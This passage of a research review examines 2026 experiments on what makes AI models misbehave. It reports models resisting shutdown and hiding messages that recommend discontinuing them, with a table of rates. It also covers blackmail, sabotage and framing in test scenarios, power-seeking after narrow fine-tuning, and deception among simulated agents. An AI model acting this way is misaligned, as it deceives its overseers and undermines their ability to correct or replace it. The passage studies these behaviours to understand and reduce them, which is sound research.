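The largest experiment on changes of this kind comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message or dismissing a security alert. They varied 12 features of each workplace, with a few exceptions where a feature didn't fit. Six were strategic, meaning that a planner pursuing a goal should care about them:

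- whether the model had a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted
- whether the model faced replacement or a milder threat
- whether people would review its actions
- whether the disapproved action would work
- whether its reasoning was private

The other six were instructions to avoid misbehaviour, instructions to act independently or consult people, advice on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label on the model's reasoning section.

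They chose the features' values at random and independently of one another, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. They then fitted a logistic model, in which each feature multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by some amount:

P(misbehaviour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − c₂ − … − c₁₂)).

Here b sets the baseline for a given model and workplace, and each c is the effect of one feature's current value. If the odds are 1 to 9 (10 per cent) and a threat doubles them, they become 2 to 9 (18 per cent). Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds to percentage points because a rise from 1 to 5 per cent is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50 to 54.

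Strategic and non-strategic features explained behaviour about equally well, with the strategic share slightly over half. For most of the 17 models with enough data, that share was between 30 and 70 per cent, and it showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions not to misbehave and instructions about independence had the largest effects.

The most consistent trend was that more capable models responded more to goal conflict. Much of this trend came from one workplace, where a user asked the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models often asked the user to confirm first, which counted as misbehaviour because the email went unsent. When the researchers dropped this workplace and three others where the misbehaviour was debatable, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly in the more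 capable half of the models, so the evidence that capable models are becoming more strategic is weak.

### Rival explanations that only changes can separate

Järviniemi and colleagues study changes rather than rates, and one example they give is a model that resists shutdown in a scenario designed to produce resistance. The model may have a general propensity for self-preservation, or it may be that a clever enough scenario could push it into anything. To help tell these apart, researchers can add and remove the threat of shutdown and check whether the model interferes with people's plans more when it is threatened.

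In the other example, a newly trained model interferes with shutdown much less than its predecessors. It may have a weaker drive to survive, or it may only have learned to leave people's procedures alone. The model would behave differently under each explanation if a threat to its existence didn't look like a shutdown procedure. To find out which explanation is right, an experimenter can compare how often the model interferes when interfering could save it and when it couldn't. The makers of the chess robot could use the same comparison to find out whether they had removed a drive or only one way of acting on it.

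They also warn against circular analysis, which means searching for a scenario that produces some behaviour and then using the same scenario to explain it. Suppose 20 versions of a scenario all contain a threat, and each has a true misbehaviour rate of 5 per cent. With ten runs of each version, there is about an 83 per cent chance that at least one version shows misbehaviour in two or more runs. An experimenter who keeps that version, deletes the threat and sees the rate fall back to 5 per cent will wrongly conclude that the threat caused the higher rate, which was due to chance. Repeating the runs before deleting the threat would reveal this. Repetition wouldn't help if the chosen wording raised the rate only in that exact combination, because almost any edit would then lower it.

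This study faced that danger because its first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour. The researchers therefore tested each revision on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models. Some bias may remain because they included goal conflict in 75 per cent of the combinations, and so tuned the scenarios mostly with conflict present.

### Actions that can't work

If misbehaviour is a means to a goal, models should do it less when it can't succeed. In *Propensity Inference*, whether it could succeed had only a small effect, and an exploratory check found no sign that this mattered more when the model had a stated goal. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that models respond more to the salient parts of a story than to consequences. The result counts against both the unified account and the subgoal list. It also contrasts with *Instrumental Choices*, where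 agents almost never took a permitted shortcut that was useless.

The difference may arise because the threats and conflicts were more obvious than the signs that an action would fail. Threats and conflicts often filled several paragraphs, while the sign that withholding an email was pointless might be a calendar entry showing that the user would meet the recipient later that day. A model that missed the entry could still be choosing its actions based on whether it expected them to work.

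Three of the workplaces come close to comparing drives directly. In each, a model sorts office messages for a chief executive and can hide one that recommends a change to the model's future. The message recommends discontinuing the model in one workplace, cancelling its planned improvements in another, and cancelling its wider rollout in the third. These are the rates of hiding the message, calculated from the published counts.

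| Model | Discontinue it | Cancel improvements | Cancel rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 25% | 21% | 20% |
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 22% | 23% | 22% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 13% | 13% | 11% |
| **Claude Opus 4** | 12% | 10% | 12% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rates vary widely between models, but each model's rates are nearly the same across the three versions. If survival, self-improvement and expansion were independent drives, we would not expect the rates to match so closely. The match is also hard to explain with a single power-seeking tendency, because a model loses far more power by being discontinued than by missing an upgrade. A general habit fits better, such as siding with the AI project or misjudging which messages matter. A fourth version, with a message about cancelling an ordinary office tool, would help to show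 which habit it is.

### Training on one narrow fault

Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised set of examples. In the first demonstration of emergent misalignment, in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure computer code, and it began to answer unrelated questions by expressing a desire to preserve itself and take over the world. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment and compared the resulting model with a copy of GPT-4o trained on secure code.

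| Test | Trained on insecure code | Trained on secure code |
|---|---|---|
| **What it would do as ruler of the world** | 66.8% | 96.7% |
| **What it would wish for** | 65.9% | 98.0% |
| **Truthfulness about common myths** | 63.5% | 83.0% |
| **Answering someone fed up with her husband** | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| **Refusing harmful requests** | 98.1% | 99.0% |

This is close to the third change in the chess example. The training examples didn't mention power or give the model a task for which power would be useful, yet its answers about power became much worse. It also became much less truthful about myths, though being untruthful about them brings no power to anyone. A change of character explains this pattern more simply than the unified account does. A defender of that account could reply that the model had acquired a malicious goal and would need power to pursue it, but the model told a stranger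 its plan, which an agent calculating how to gain power would have good reason to avoid. The change can't just be a weaker refusal mechanism, since the model still refused nearly all harmful requests.

Only two of 12 open models became reliably misaligned when Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the training with a different random seed. Both had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven training runs that produced it, stopping early prevented it and kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned.

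There may also be more than one shared cause. Training damaged general alignment in 7 runs and truthfulness in 13, but it damaged both in only 5. If all 23 runs with alignment scores also had truthfulness scores, about four would show both kinds of damage by chance even if the two were unrelated. The 240 test sentences include separate groups for power-seeking and self-preservation, but the main results combine all eight groups, so they don't show whether those two drives changed together.

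Further training can also partly reverse the change. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, then retrained them on the same questions with right ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of the models' answers rose from 0.07 to 0.71, then fell to 0.43. The rate at which they chose harmful intentions in hypothetical situations rose from 0 to 0.92, then fell to 0.09. The models' descriptions of themselves as evil, feared or dishonest also increased after the first training and decreased after the second. When asked openly about their goals, some misaligned models gave power-seeking answers.

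Correct trivia seems unlikely to change a calculation about whether power is useful, so the recovery also favours a shared cause. However, the recovery was uneven, since stated intentions returned almost to normal while harmful answers remained common. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the most harmful of ten answers to each question. Both studies also mainly measure models' written answers to questions, and a model that writes about ruling the world may not act differently when it can take credits or avoid a shutdown.

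### Teaching actions and teaching reasons

Anthropic's efforts to stop its models from blackmailing people give some idea of what happens when developers train away a specific behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used three tests in which an agent with a strong goal could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22 per cent of runs. The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaved well. In some cases the assistant was tempted to sabotage a competing AI to advance its goal, and in others to avoid being shut down.

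| Training | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|
| **None** | 22% |
| **Similar cases, good behaviour** | 15% |
| **Similar cases, good behaviour with ethical reasons** | 3% |
| **The same, nearly three times as much data** | about 1% |
| **Advice to users facing dilemmas** | about 1% |

In the training examples for the last row, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule, and the model gave careful ethical advice. The model itself was never under threat. These examples totalled 3 million tokens (word fragments), against 85 million for the large set of similar cases. Training on them also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit covering many other situations. Training on cases like the tests had not reduced misbehaviour on such audits, even when the examples included reasons. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 per cent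 when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act.

The failure to carry over is evidence against the idea that training on a few temptations weakens one general tendency to seek power. It is compatible with independent drives, with a list of subgoals, and with a general tendency that the training blocked only in familiar settings. The success of the advice training fits the shared-cause account well. It is harder to explain if the drives are independent, because advising a user about a copyright dispute involves neither the drive to survive nor the drive to acquire resources.

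Claude Sonnet 4 was considerably more willing to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, even though the name doesn't affect how useful sabotage is to the agent's goal. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on what it learned from fiction about how AIs behave when it is given another name. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although few of the stories resembled the test.

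The drives could still be means to the model's goal after all of this. In one sample of reasoning from before the training, the model writes that it must act because decommissioning would end its ability to serve its goal. In a sample from after the training, it still writes that the decision conflicts with its goal, but not that this justifies resisting. Survival may be as useful to the model as before, but now outweighed by a general scruple. A shared cause like this would weaken every drive that involves wronging somebody, however the drives are connected, and might leave harmless ways of gaining power unaffected.

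The same training can also affect models with different characters differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were supposed to have, then gave them identical fine-tuning. Models whose documents described different values generalized differently from the fine-tuning. An experimenter who trains away one drive in one model therefore can't assume that doing so would affect the other drives the same way in another model.

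### Changing what agents value

Instructions are a quicker way to alter an agent's goals. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents that worked in three factories and died if they ran out of resources. The agents could also give resources away, attack each other or pay to merge factories. In each experiment, the researchers told agents to embrace or reject one of ten human values, such as benevolence, tradition or power. GPT-5 then read the records and counted seven kinds of behaviour, scoring power-seeking and self-preservation separately.

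Valuing power increased power-seeking and betrayal more than anything else did. It also correlated with deception (0.87 across runs) and, less strongly, with cooperation (0.67). Some of the cooperation was probably a means to power, since one agent in the records protected its early lead with defensive alliances as well as attacks. These results count against independent drives of fixed strength, because a few sentences about values changed how agents behaved towards each other.

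These results can't separate the other accounts, mainly because of the wording of the instructions. Agents told to value power were described as pursuing authority and influence, "believing strength defines respect and survival". If self-preservation rose along with power-seeking, the agents might have worked out that power requires staying alive, or they might have responded to the word "survival". Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their instructions can't change one value without disturbing others. A better test of the unified account would give agents goals that mention neither power nor survival, such as planting trees or copying books, and compare goals that need many resources with goals that need few.

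### Pushing on one internal direction

Steering changes a language model's internal state while it runs, without further training. That state consists of long lists of numbers that represent what the model is processing. Researchers compare these numbers when the model gives, for example, self-preserving and neutral answers, and treat the average difference as a direction. They can then add some of that direction to the model's internal state or subtract it.

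*Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports that adding a self-preservation direction to a model whose survival was under threat made risky choices more common, and subtracting it made them less common. Adding or subtracting a large amount could damage the model's general performance. The experiment supports the idea that something inside the model promotes self-preservation, but risky choices under threat are only one kind of behaviour, so the result is consistent with every account.

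*OPIUM* (2026) comes closer to measuring how steering one trait changes other behavior. It singles out survival instinct and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown) as having strong side effects when steered, and measures those effects by how often the model complies with 320 malicious requests. Helping a stranger commit a crime doesn't help the model survive or gain power, so a link between survival instinct and compliance looks like the result of a shared cause. No published study seems to have steered survival instinct and then measured how much an agent wants money, information or an unchanged goal.

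Such a study would have to account for the side effects of steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) cites a benchmark, SteeringSafety, in which steering one trait often changed others unintentionally. Some of these changes occur because the directions for different traits overlap. Suppose the directions for survival and resources each have length 1 and overlap by 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Adding one unit of the survival direction then also moves the model's activations half a unit along the resource direction, before the model has computed anything from the change.

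*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) corrects for this by inverting the table of overlaps. In the example, the experimenter would add 4/3 of the survival direction and subtract 2/3 of the resource direction. This moves the model 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 along survival and 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 along resources. In tests on opinions about climate, the correction raised from 5.9 to 14.0 per cent a score for hitting the intended value without disturbing others.

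The correction could remove too much for a test of the four accounts. If survival and resources are two forms of one tendency, their directions may overlap for that reason, and subtracting the overlap would remove the connection the experimenter wanted to find. She should therefore steer both with and without the correction. If steering towards survival with the correction still makes the agent want more resources, the change must come from what the model computes after the steering, as it would if the agent wanted resources in order to survive. If the correction makes the effect disappear, the overlap might have been a common tendency or an accident of how she found the two directions.
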